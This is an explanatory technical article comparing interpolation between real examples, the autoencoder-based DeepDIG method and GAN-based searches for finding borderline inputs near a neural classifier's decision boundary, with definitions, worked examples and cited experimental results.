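# Finding inputs near a classifier's decision boundary: DeepDIG and generative adversarial networks compared with interpolation between real examples

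## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and borderline examples

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by labelling a photograph as a cat or a dog. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can write down or draw the boundary of such a network. Researchers therefore study the boundary through individual inputs on or near it.

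Interpolation finds inputs near the decision boundary by blending two real examples of different classes until the predicted class flips. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) introduces DeepDIG, which trains autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) to push real examples across the boundary, then searches between the results. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce realistic new images, and a search can steer those images towards the boundary. The three methods return different kinds of input, and they are harder to compare because authors use the same word for different things.

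### Regions, boundaries and distances

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel for colour. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 pixels by 28, or 784 numbers. Each of the cat and dog photographs that Guan and Loew (2020) used in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* is stored as 67,500 numbers. An image can therefore be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

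Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, treat a classifier as a function f that maps each input x to a list of values f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, one per class. The network's last step, softmax, makes the values positive and makes them add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the largest value. All inputs with the same predicted class form that class's decision region, and the decision boundary consists of the inputs where two or more classes tie for the largest value. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) gives the same definition. For example, a scrawled digit is on the boundary if its probabilities are 0.48 for 4, 0.48 for 9 and 0.04 in total for the other digits.

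The distance between two inputs is usually measured as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Mickisch and colleagues note that computing the margin exactly is generally intractable for deep networks, so they search for a nearby input with a different predicted class and use the distance to it as an upper bound.

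"Near the boundary" can mean a small distance or nearly equal probabilities, and the two measures can give very different results. For example, a simple two-class classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs, s = w·x + b, and turns it into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The boundary is where s = 0, and the distance from x to it is |s| divided by the length of w. An input at distance 0.2 on the positive side gets a probability of 0.55 if w has length 1, but 0.98 if w has length 20.

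Real networks behave this way too. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, found an MNIST image of an 8 that their network classified as a 3 with probability 98%. The boundary between 3 and 8 was only 0.16 away from it. The next nearest, between 3 and 5, was 0.56 away. (They measured these distances on a compressed version of each image, with 100 numbers in place of 784.)

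### Three notions and two test cases

Ian Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing the 2013 paper that introduced it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, concedes that the field has no standard definition and that usage has drifted. He prefers a broad sense that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, such as a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag to fool an image tagger. Most research uses the narrower original sense, in which an adversarial example is a real input changed slightly so that its true class stays the same but the classifier's answer becomes wrong.

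Some definitions of an adversarial example leave out the true class of the changed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three common formulas for an original input x and a changed input x′. The first requires the predicted class of x′ to differ from the predicted class of x, the second from the true class of x, and the third from the true class of x′. Suppose someone adds enough ink to a 5 to make it a real 6, and the classifier labels both images correctly. The first two formulas count the 6 as an adversarial example, although the classifier has made no mistake. Only the third excludes it, but the third is the hardest to apply because nobody has labelled the changed inputs.

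Researchers usually keep the change to an input small and assume that its correct label stays the same, but a small Euclidean distance doesn't guarantee this. Goodfellow shows an MNIST 4 and 9 that are 2.83 apart, while a 4 and a noisy copy of it are 4.8 apart.

The most careful definition is in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). It sets the classifier beside a "ground-truth classifier", which stands for how a human would label the input and which has an extra value, 0, for inputs that belong to no relevant class. An input x′ is then an adversarial example to x if three conditions hold:

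- the distance between x and x′ is smaller than some chosen limit;
- the ground truth puts both in the same class, and that class is not 0;
- the classifier is right about x and wrong about x′.

A borderline example is an input for which the classifier assigns nearly equal probability to two classes. An input can meet this definition without having a true class, being derived from another input, or looking like real data. Karimi and colleagues also require resemblance to real data, but that requirement is better left out because whether a method's outputs look real is one of the disputed points in comparing the methods.

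The closest boundary point to a real input is the point on the decision boundary nearest to that input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call any point on the boundary a flip point, and they look for the closest one by minimising distance under the constraint that two classes tie. Every closest boundary point is a borderline example, but a borderline example may be far from every real input.

Guan and Loew work with two-class classifiers and count borderline examples as adversarial, using the term "adversarial example" for any input with f(x) ≈ 0.5. Karimi and colleagues, by contrast, write that adversarial examples are close to the boundary but are not borderline.

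Mixing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, pixel by pixel, in whatever proportion makes the classifier give 0.5 to each class produces a borderline example. Guan and Loew print several such inputs and remark that they look like mixed cat and dog photos. The blend is not an adversarial example in the ordinary sense, because a person sees two animals in it, so it has no single true class for the classifier to get wrong, and the textbook's ground truth would be 0. The change is not slight either, since a half-and-half blend is half as far from each photograph as the two photographs are from each other. The blend is also not necessarily the closest boundary point to the cat, because the search went only towards that particular dog.

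Changing the pixels of a handwritten 5 by amounts too small to see, until the classifier assigns it to class 6, produces an adversarial example by all three formulas, because people still see a 5. It is also borderline if the classifier gives 6 and 5 nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.49 and 0.48, but not if it gives them 0.97 and 0.02. Karimi and colleagues' rule is therefore too strong as a general statement, although it fits attacks that push for a confident wrong answer. Some attacks stop as soon as the class changes, and these can produce borderline examples.

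The altered 5 puts an upper limit on the distance from the original to the closest boundary point. A straight line from the original to the altered copy starts in one decision region and ends in another, so it must cross the boundary, and the closest boundary point can be no farther away than that crossing. The closest point can be much nearer than the altered image. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran a standard attack, with a distance limit of 0.5, on one image and a network that separates ships from planes. The attack returned an adversarial example 0.494 away, but their own search found a boundary point only 0.178 away. For another image, whose closest boundary point was 2.14 away, no adversarial example existed within the limit. Their search is not guaranteed to find the closest point, so the true distances may be smaller.

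Another reason not to treat adversarial examples as representative of the whole boundary is that their surroundings can differ from those of ordinary examples. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) compared the distances to the boundary and the neighbouring classes around both kinds of example, and found this difference in the adversarial examples they tested.

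### When a third class wins

An input where two classes tie is always on the decision boundary if the classifier has only those two classes, but may not be if it has more. Karimi and colleagues define the boundary between classes s and t as all inputs where f_s(x) = f_t(x), without requiring those values to be the highest. An input with probabilities of 0.2 for s, 0.2 for t and 0.6 for a third class meets this definition, yet it is well inside the third class's region.

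Two classes can tie at a point that is not on the decision boundary, as a toy classifier shows. Each input is a pair of numbers (u, v), and the scores before softmax are u for class A, −u for class B and v for class C. A and B tie along the line u = 0. Where v is below 0 on this line, both score higher than C, so the line is the boundary between A and B. Where v is above 0, C scores higher than both, so the line lies inside C's region. At the point (0, 1.1), the probabilities of A, B and C are almost exactly 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the nearest input with a different predicted class is about 0.78 away.

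The flip points of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary avoid this because their search also requires that no other class score higher than the tied pair. The boundary between two classes is therefore the set of inputs where both are equally probable and no other class is more probable. Borderline examples for a pair must meet the same condition, except that the two probabilities need only be nearly equal.

The looser definition is common. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) both use it. It often causes no problem. If a search starts from an input inside A's region and finds the nearest tie between A and any other class, that tie is on the edge of A's region, so no third class can score higher there. Paiton and colleagues search for nearby boundary points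 this way, without choosing a target class.

A search that targets a particular class can end at a point where a third class wins. In the toy classifier, the input (1, 0.5) belongs to A. The nearest point where A and B tie is (0, 0.5), at distance 1, but C wins there. The nearest point on the true boundary between A and B is (0, 0), at distance 1.12. The nearest change of class is towards C, only 0.35 away.

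DeepDIG specifies its target class, but its final search stops and reports a failure whenever it lands in a third class. The flaw in the written definition therefore does not affect the examples that the method returns.

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), which presents the GAN-based tool Mimicry, describes the boundary too narrowly. It places the boundary between n classes where each has probability exactly 1/n. For two classes that means 0.5 and 0.5, which would exclude an input with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, although its top two classes are tied. Softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly zero, so in a ten-class problem no input could meet the two-class condition exactly. The condition makes sense as a target to approach.

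### What people want the inputs for

One use of boundary points is measuring robustness, or how much an input can change before the classifier's answer flips. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, while networks trained on three image collections. The margins rose sharply after the first pass through the data, then kept falling as accuracy improved. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Robustness depends on the closest boundary point, so a blend of two photographs is of little use for measuring it.

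Weißl and colleagues explain that testers of ordinary programs try the smallest and largest permitted values and their neighbours, because bugs are common there. An image classifier has no such list of edge values, so testers look for inputs near a change of class, such as an image of a 5 that gets a high probability for both 5 and 6. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) distinguishes this boundary testing from robustness testing, which changes existing inputs while preserving their meaning. Boundary testing looks for new inputs to which the classifier gives similar probabilities for different classes. These inputs must be recognisable, because a tester learns very little from a failure on a meaningless image.

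Boundary points can also be used to explain a classifier's decisions, which is their third use. The difference between an input and its closest boundary point is the smallest change that would change the decision. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried this on census records, with a network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one high earner, the closest boundary point had slightly different working hours (59.8 a week, down from 60), a different type of employer and a different race, and they say the influence of race should be questioned. The distance to the boundary also works as a measure of confidence. On a breast cancer data set, their network assigned a probability of at least 97.4% to every wrong answer, so the probabilities were no help in spotting mistakes. But the average distance to the boundary was 0.022 for mistakes and 0.103 for correct answers.

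Guan and Loew instead wanted to measure how complicated the whole boundary is, because they hypothesized that networks with simpler boundaries do better on new data. This requires thousands of points spread over the boundary, and no single point matters much. They generated the points by interpolating between real training examples, and acknowledged that this ties the number of points to the size of the data set. They briefly mentioned DeepDIG and GANs as alternatives in their discussion but tried neither.

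## The case for interpolating between real examples

Interpolation is the simplest of the three methods. It needs two real examples of different classes and a classifier that someone can run, whereas DeepDIG and GAN-based searches also need extra networks that someone has to train. If a and b are the two examples, every blend of them has the form

x = λa + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1.

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from b to a. At λ = 0.37, each pixel is 37% of its value in a plus 63% of its value in b, so a pixel with brightness 200 in a and 100 in b becomes 137. The aim is to find a λ at which the predicted class changes.

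### Why the line must cross the boundary

Guan and Loew's classifiers output a single number f(x) between 0 and 1, and predict class 1 if it is below 0.5 and class 2 otherwise. Suppose f(a) is 0.1 and f(b) is 0.9 for two real examples a and b. A neural network's output is continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem, f equals 0.5 somewhere on the line between a and b. At least one borderline example therefore lies between them, however complicated the network is.

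The guarantee depends on the predicted classes of a and b, not their true classes. If a network classifies a cat as a dog, the line from that cat to a correctly classified dog starts and ends in the same decision region and may never leave it. Guan and Loew's networks classified more than 95% of their training images correctly, so few of their pairs can have failed this way. Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, first discard every misclassified example, then use interpolation to explain the model's predictions about people's health and income.

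The classifier's output needs to be continuous only to guarantee a point where it equals exactly 0.5. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so its output jumps and may never equal 0.5. Its predicted class still changes somewhere on the line between two examples it classifies differently, and Sin and Toutounchian apply the same search to random forests.

With more than two classes, the line must still leave a's decision region, but it may enter a third class's region before it reaches b's. A line from a 4 to a 9 could pass through blends that the classifier labels 8, and might never touch the pairwise boundary between 4 and 9. Guan and Loew tested only two-class problems. For problems with more classes, they suggest treating one class against all the rest, which finds the edge of that class's region but does not identify the class on the other side. Karimi and colleagues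 compared interpolation with DeepDIG on problems with more than two classes.

### Scanning and bisection

Guan and Loew's published algorithm scans the line by raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/256. It evaluates f at each blend and returns the one whose output is closest to 0.5. This takes 257 evaluations, counting both ends. The step is fine enough for ordinary images, whose pixels take whole values from 0 to 255, because it changes every pixel by less than one brightness level.

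They add that binary search, or bisection, is faster. Bisection evaluates the midpoint of the line and keeps the half whose ends still have different predicted classes, then does the same to that half. Suppose the class changes at λ = 0.37, so that the classifier assigns blends below 0.37 to b's class and blends above it to a's class:

| Step | Midpoint λ | Predicted class | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
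| 1 | 0.5 | a's | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | b's | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | a's | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | b's | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.3438 | b's | 0.3438 to 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.3594 | b's | 0.3594 to 0.375 |
| 7 | 0.3672 | b's | 0.3672 to 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.3711 | a's | 0.3672 to 0.3711 |

After eight evaluations, bisection has narrowed the interval to a width of 1/256, the same as one step of the scan. The two ends also need evaluating, but only once per image. For each network trained on cats and dogs, Guan and Loew drew 6,000 pairs of images, and in the setting they report in most detail, each pair led to 16 lines. Scanning the resulting 96,000 lines per network would take about 24.7 million evaluations, compared with 768,000 for bisection.

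Sin and Toutounchian prove that bisection can get arbitrarily close to a change of class. If a and b are a distance L apart, then after k steps the remaining segment has length L/2^k, which is below a tolerance ε once k exceeds log₂(L/ε). For the MNIST 4 and 9 that Goodfellow shows, which are 2.83 apart, 12 steps shorten the segment to less than 0.001.

Bisection finds only one crossing, even if the line has several. Suppose the class changes at λ = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The midpoint 0.5 gets a's class, so bisection discards everything above 0.5, including the other two crossings, and closes in on 0.2. A scan passes over all three, but Guan and Loew's version keeps only the blend whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, so the crossing it returns depends on where the steps fall.

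The crossing can also be much farther from a than the closest boundary point is. For example, if the boundary in the plane is the line u = 0, with a at (1, 0) and b at (−1, 4), the line from a to b crosses the boundary at (0, 2), which is 2.24 from a. The closest boundary point to a is (0, 0), at a distance of only 1.

### Guan and Loew's argument

Guan and Loew argue that interpolated boundary points suit their purpose of predicting how well a network does on new data. They assume that only the part of the boundary close to the data matters, and they call this part the effective segment. A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, including random static, so much of its boundary separates inputs that nobody will ever give it. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues also observe, in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018), that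 networks divide the whole input space among the known classes, although real examples may occupy only a small portion of it.

The premise comes from older work on choosing which measurements to feed a classifier. *Feature extraction and classification algorithms for high-dimensional data*, from Purdue University, introduced the term "effective decision boundary" for the part of the boundary that helps tell classes apart. Lee and Landgrebe, in *Feature Extraction Based on Decision Boundaries*, used the boundary to separate informative measurements from redundant ones. The premise is reasonable if the new data resemble the old, but it is weaker for security, because an attacker can choose inputs unlike any training example.

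The next premise is that lines between real examples cross the effective segment. Guan and Loew show this for a two-dimensional toy data set, where the points visibly trace the boundary, and assume it for photographs. Sin and Toutounchian prove the weaker claim that each feature of an interpolated point stays between that feature's smallest and largest values in the data. This rules out impossible values, such as a patient's age of 150, but not unlikely combinations of ordinary values.

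Geometry gives the premise some further support. In high-dimensional data, the distances between examples are often similar. If every pair of examples is a distance D apart, the midpoint of two examples is D/2 from each of them and about 0.87D from every other example, so it is closer to the data than the examples are to one another. But this is Euclidean distance, and a blend of a cat image and a dog image can be close to both without looking like either.

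The last premise is that random search won't work in high dimensions. Guan and Loew say that even finding one random input with f(x) near 0 and another with f(x) near 1 is difficult, because one of the two regions may be tiny. They ran no experiment on this, but Sin and Toutounchian timed a grid, the most thorough blind search, and it scaled badly with dimension. With two features, a grid of 22,500 points took 28.1 seconds and found 311 boundary points, while bisection on a graphics processor found 793,845 in 2.4 seconds. With ten features and ten values for each, the grid has 10 billion points and ran out of memory at 745 gigabytes. With 50 features, bisection still found 689,574 points in 6.2 seconds.

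Guan and Loew conclude that drawing lines between real examples is a good way to put many points on the effective segment. They want many points because a few could happen to fall in a row across a lumpy boundary. The boundary would then look flat, and the complexity score they compute from the points would be too low.

The size of the data set limits how many pairs of examples can be interpolated, but this limit is looser than it sounds. Sin and Toutounchian point out that N examples, split evenly between two classes, give N²/4 pairs. Guan and Loew's cat and dog training set had about 2,048 images, which gives about a million pairs. But the lines between these pairs all join the same 2,048 photographs, so the boundary points found on them are much less varied than their number suggests. And if one class has a single example, there are only N − 1 pairs. The method needs only training data,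 though, so when data are scarce nobody has to hold any back for testing.

### Choosing better pairs

Random pairs are the simplest choice, but several authors have tried to improve on them. Guan and Loew themselves wanted groups of points on the same small patch of boundary. They draw a random pair a and b, find b's nearest neighbours among the training examples in its class, and interpolate from a to b and each neighbour. These lines cross the boundary close together.

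In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) look for the boundary point nearest to a given input. They pick the k closest training examples of the opposite class, bisect the line from the input to each, and keep the nearest crossing. This estimates the closest boundary point better than a single random pair does, but it still tries only k directions. They then sample inputs on both sides of the crossing, label them with the classifier, and fit a simple linear model, whose coefficients give the direction in which the smallest change would switch the class.

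Pixel distance is a poor guide to which images are alike. Abbasi and colleagues therefore choose each image's partner by the network's internal features, which are the numbers that the last convolutional layer computes from an image. The partner is the nearest image of a different class by these numbers. They say this is both cheaper and more accurate than comparing pixels. The blending still happens in pixels, so the method affects only who is paired with whom. (GAN-based methods can also draw the line itself in a different space, between latent vectors.)

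A more recent rule comes from engineering, where the two classes are designs that fail and designs that don't. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (2026) pairs two examples of different classes, a and b, only if they are "Gabriel neighbours", meaning that no other example lies inside the sphere whose diameter is the line between them. An example c lies inside the sphere if its squared distances to a and b add up to less than the squared distance between a and b. With a at (0, 0) and b at (4, 0), an example at (2, 1) blocks the pair because 5 + 5 is less than 16, but one at (2, 3) does not, because 13 + 13 is more than 16. The method takes the midpoint of each pair as a boundary point without running any classifier.

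The Gabriel rule removes pairs whose line passes close to other data, and as the data set grows, the remaining pairs get closer to the boundary. The rule probably helps less with images, which can be nearly the same distance apart. If all examples are the same distance D apart, the rule keeps every pair, because a third example removes a pair only when the sum of its squared distances to the two is less than the squared distance between them, and D² + D² is more than D².

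*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) chooses between pairs of classes instead of pairs of examples. It draws pictures of how a classifier's decision regions change during training, so it needs boundary points from all 45 pairs of classes in a ten-class problem. It favours pairs of classes that have few points so far and, to a lesser extent, pairs for which earlier searches succeeded. It also caps λ at 0.4 so that one image always dominates the blend. With this cap, the search is no longer guaranteed to find a boundary point. If the only crossing between two images is at λ = 0.5, the search can't reach it, even if the images swap places.

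### Uses in training, copying and explanation

Most published uses of interpolation date from 2018 to 2024 and involve networks that are small by today's standards, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Abbasi and colleagues used blends to train a network to reject suspicious inputs. They gave the network an extra "dustbin" class and filled it with 15,000 half-and-half blends of correctly classified images from different classes. Some versions also had dustbin images from an unrelated collection, such as printed letters for a network that reads digits. They then tested the networks on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that pushes an image just across the nearest boundary. They made these examples with a separately trained network, so the attack had no access to the network under test. The error rate is the share of adversarial examples that a network neither classified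 correctly nor rejected:

| Contents of the dustbin class | Error rate, MNIST | Error rate, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| No dustbin class | 98.1% | 43.2% |
| Blends only | 12.1% | 40.4% |
| Unrelated images only | 83.8% | 22.6% |
| Both | 4.8% | 16.9% |

Blends on their own worked very well for digits and hardly at all for photographs, although they improved both networks when Abbasi and colleagues combined them with unrelated images in training. Training on blends alone also did little to make the networks reject unrelated images, with 48% of the printed letters rejected in the digit task and 5% of the unrelated photographs in the CIFAR-10 task. Abbasi and colleagues describe the blends as samples from around the decision boundary, but they fixed λ at 0.5 and never searched for the value at which a blend crosses the boundary. In the worked example above, the midpoint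 is well inside a's region. The experiment therefore supports blends as examples of what lies between classes, but is weaker evidence about the boundary itself.

Bisection also works without real examples. In *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*, Unceta, Palacios and colleagues (2019) want to replace an old classifier whose training data no longer exist. They draw random inputs until two get different predicted classes, bisect between them until the ends are 0.01 apart, and then walk along the boundary in short steps that switch from side to side. They combine these points with an equal number of purely random ones, label them all with the old classifier, and train a copy on them.

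On six data sets, with four kinds of copy for each, purely random sampling beat the boundary method 8 times, lost 3 times and tied 13 times. This doesn't necessarily contradict Guan and Loew's doubts about random search, because the data sets were tables of measurements, with far fewer dimensions than photographs, and the copies had to match the old classifier everywhere, not just near real data. Unceta and colleagues also advise against random sampling when one class takes up a much smaller volume than the others, which is the situation Guan and Loew worry about.

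*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) uses boundary points to estimate how far to trust explanations that score each feature's influence on a prediction. Where the boundary is very crooked, two similar patients with the same prediction can get different top features, so the method reports more uncertainty there. For neural networks, the method adapts DeepDIG and bisects between a real example and an adversarially altered copy of it, rather than between two real examples.

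One test of the method used networks trained with increasing penalties on large weights, which should make the boundary simpler. Average uncertainty fell from 0.236 to 0.078 on MNIST, as expected, but only from 0.029 to 0.028 on CIFAR-10.

Sin and Toutounchian (2025) make the most direct recent use of lines between real examples. They look for counterfactual explanations, meaning the smallest change to a person's data that would change the model's prediction. They bisect between random pairs of correctly classified people, store the points where the lines cross the decision boundary, and return the stored point closest to the person whose prediction is being explained. If a model predicts that someone has heart disease, Sin and Toutounchian hope the difference between that person's data and the returned point will suggest a treatment plan. However, a change that alters the model's prediction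 may not improve the patient's health, and they have not tested any treatment.

They compared the distances with those from two software libraries, DiCE and Alibi. On artificial data with 20 features and a simple linear classifier, bisection found counterfactuals at an average distance of 5.4, against 10.2 for the best of DiCE's three methods, which also treat the model as a black box. Alibi instead follows the model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. On a neural network with two features, the distances were nearly equal, at 1.51 for Alibi and 1.53 for bisection. With 20 features, they were 0.89 for Alibi and 2.20 for bisection.

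Bisection did better on the heart disease data, where the rules allowed only limited changes. For a neural network, the distance from the method's suggestion to the nearest boundary point that bisection had found was 6.5 for bisection and 11.8 for Alibi. But this comparison is biased towards Sin and Toutounchian's method, which picks its suggestion by minimising that same distance.

Sin and Toutounchian attribute the gap on 20 features to the sparsity of their boundary points, and propose drawing extra starting points from a small ball around each real example. Gradient search needs a model with usable gradients, which a random forest lacks. *ABLE* (2025), another explanation method, fits a simple model to pairs of adversarial examples on either side of the boundary near an input, rather than to random samples around the input.

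## The case for DeepDIG

A half-and-half blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph shows both animals. DeepDIG avoids this by starting from one real image and changing it just enough to affect the classifier's answer. The user chooses a source class and a target class, and the method returns altered source-class images to which the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities for the two classes. Karimi and Tang also describe the problem in a short paper, *Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), and a conference version of the method followed as *Decision Boundaries of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), with public code.

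### What a borderline example should be

Karimi and colleagues require a borderline example x between a source class s and a target class t to resemble real data and to have nearly equal classifier probabilities for the two classes, f_s(x) ≈ f_t(x). They argue that random search doesn't produce examples that resemble real data, and that ordinary adversarial examples don't have nearly equal probabilities for the two classes.

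The argument against random search is strong for images. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a method by Somepalli and colleagues that bisects along ten random directions from each training example. This can find a change of class, but usually far from the example. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 1/28. If the boundary is flat and 1 unit away from an MNIST image, a random line therefore typically crosses it about 28 units away. Noise of that size, spread over 784 pixels, changes a typical pixel by its whole range, from black to white. Real boundaries curve and may be closer, but the result is still a digit covered in static.

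The argument against adversarial examples is weaker, because some attacks end near a tie. Even an adversarial example far from a tie can be useful, because it lies on the wrong side of the boundary and can serve as one of the two endpoints for bisection. DeepDIG uses adversarial examples in this way.

*Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* supports requiring generated inputs to resemble real examples. It explains that as a network learns, its decision regions become highly structured around the training data and lack structure elsewhere. This fits Guan and Loew's idea of an effective segment, so the two sides agree about which part of the boundary matters but disagree about how to find inputs near it.

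### Pushing an image across the boundary and back

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a code that is usually much shorter, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. For example, an autoencoder for MNIST might compress an image from 784 numbers to 32 and then expand it back to 784. Training reduces the squared difference between input and output. Because the code is short, the network has to learn what the images have in common, such as typical pen strokes.

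DeepDIG trains its first autoencoder, A1, on images of the source class, with a second term added to the usual loss:

loss of A1 = ‖x − A1(x)‖² + α · (−log f_t(A1(x)))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which keeps the output close to x. The second is the cross-entropy for the target class t, which is large when the classifier gives the output a low probability of being in t. Using natural logarithms, −log f_t is 4.6 when f_t is 0.01, 0.7 when it is 0.5 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. The weight α sets the importance of changing the class relative to staying close to x. Training updates A1's weights and leaves the classifier fixed.

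A1's output, x′ = A1(x), should look like the source class but get the target class from the classifier, which makes it an adversarial example. The second autoencoder, A2, takes x′ as its input and pushes it back:

loss of A2 = ‖x′ − A2(x′)‖² + α · (−log f_s(A2(x′)))

The output x″ = A2(x′) should be close to x′, but the classifier should assign it to the source class again. This gives two similar images, x′ and x″, on opposite sides of the boundary.

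One likely benefit of A2 is that bisection runs between two autoencoder outputs, x′ and x″, which share the same smooth look. Without A2, bisection could run between x′ and the original x, which is already in the source class, but a blend of the two would mix sharp pen strokes with smoothed ones.

*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) had already trained networks to turn any input into an adversarial example for a chosen class. According to a survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), their loss also has one term for closeness to the input and one for the classifier's output, and one of their two designs is an autoencoder. Once trained, such a network needs only one pass per image, while many attacks run a new optimisation for each image.

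Baluja and Fischer try to raise the target class's probability while leaving the others unchanged, which should keep the source class a close second. DeepDIG instead trains A1 with a cross-entropy term that has no such constraint and keeps falling until f_t reaches 1. A1's outputs can therefore end up well inside the target class, so DeepDIG needs a further search to find the boundary.

### Bisection between the two outputs

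The final search uses the same bisection as interpolation, but between x″ and x′ instead of two real examples. It stops when f_s and f_t at the midpoint differ by less than 0.0001, and fails if the classifier predicts a third class there.

Suppose the source class is 1, the target class is 7, and x is a handwritten 1. A1 might add a faint bar at the top of the stroke, and A2 might make it fainter again. The probabilities below are invented, but they are consistent with a classifier whose log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) change evenly along the line from x″ to x′:

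| Image | Probability of 1 | Probability of 7 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1 |
| After A1, x′ | 0.08 | 0.90 | 7 |
| After A2, x″ | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Midpoint of x″ and x′ | 0.66 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Second midpoint | 0.29 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Third midpoint | 0.48 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Borderline example | 0.49 | 0.49 | tie |

In this example the search takes at most 15 midpoints to bring the gap below 0.0001. Scanning the same line in Guan and Loew's steps of 1/256 could leave a gap of about 0.006. The finer tolerance makes little visible difference to the image. The choice of images at the ends of the line matters more. DeepDIG blends two versions of the same 1, so the result is still roughly that 1, whereas interpolation between real examples can blend a 1 with somebody else's 7, and the result contains both digits.

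DeepDIG runs its procedure twice for each pair of classes, swapping source and target. The boundary between the digits 1 and 7 is the same in both directions, but a search that starts from 1s finds only altered 1s, which reach only part of it. A search that starts from 7s adds altered 7s. Covering all 45 pairs of a ten-class problem therefore takes 90 runs and 180 autoencoders, two per run.

DeepDIG lets the user choose both classes, an advantage over tools that accept any change of class. Weißl and colleagues later pursued the same aim with a GAN, and contrast their method with earlier testing tools, such as DeepJanus and Sinvad, that search without a target class.

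### Settings and stage results

Karimi and colleagues tested DeepDIG on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with two networks for each. They set α to 0.8 and trained for 5,000 steps. FashionMNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers.

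They checked each autoencoder by measuring the classifier's accuracy on its outputs, counting the source class as the correct answer. After A1, accuracy fell to 0.00–0.01, so almost every image had left the source class. After A2, it returned to 0.99–1.00.

These figures show that both autoencoders did what they were trained to do, on colour photographs as well as digits. Bisection therefore nearly always had two endpoints with different predicted classes. But near-zero accuracy after A1 shows only that the images left the source class. Some may have landed in a third class instead of the target, which would affect how often the whole method succeeds. Karimi and colleagues also compared that success rate with interpolation's.

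The figures also can't show whether the outputs look real. A2 is trained to make the classifier predict the source class, so the classifier's agreement is no evidence that a person would agree. Karimi and colleagues judged resemblance only by looking at samples of the output. The reconstruction error measures closeness to the original, but Euclidean distance is a poor measure of whether an image still looks right, as Goodfellow's example of the noisy 4 shows.

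On CIFAR-10, the images lost much of their colour, probably in part because the autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose that, given the short code, a pixel is equally likely to have been 0 or 1. An output of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while an output of 0 or 1 has a squared error of 0.5 on average. The autoencoder therefore does best by outputting the average of the possible values, and the average of many possible colours is dull. Digits are affected less because most of their pixels are plain black or white and easy to predict. A washed-out photograph of a frog may still be recognisable, but it is unlike the photographs the classifier was trained on, which weakens the claim that the method stays close to real data.

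### The weight α

Karimi and colleagues tuned α by hand. If α is too small, A1 minimizes its loss by copying its input, and the class never changes. If α is too large, resemblance to the input hardly affects the loss, and the outputs can drift away from the originals.

The simple two-class classifier from the first section, with w of length 5, shows why one value can't suit every image. Suppose an image is a distance m from the boundary, and an ideal A1 could choose for each image how far to move it. Moving it a distance d straight towards the boundary gives

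loss = d² + α · log(1 + e^(−5(d − m))).

This is smallest where 2d = 5α(1 − p), with p the probability of the target class. On the boundary, d = m and p = 0.5, so the image crosses only if α is greater than 0.8m. With α = 0.8, an image at distance 0.5 moves by 0.65 and reaches the target class with probability 0.68. An image at distance 1.2 moves by 1.14, just short of the boundary, with probability 0.43. Raising α tenfold moves both across the boundary, but the first image then moves by 1.07, more than twice its distance to the boundary. A real A1 is even more constrained, because one set of weights has to handle every image.

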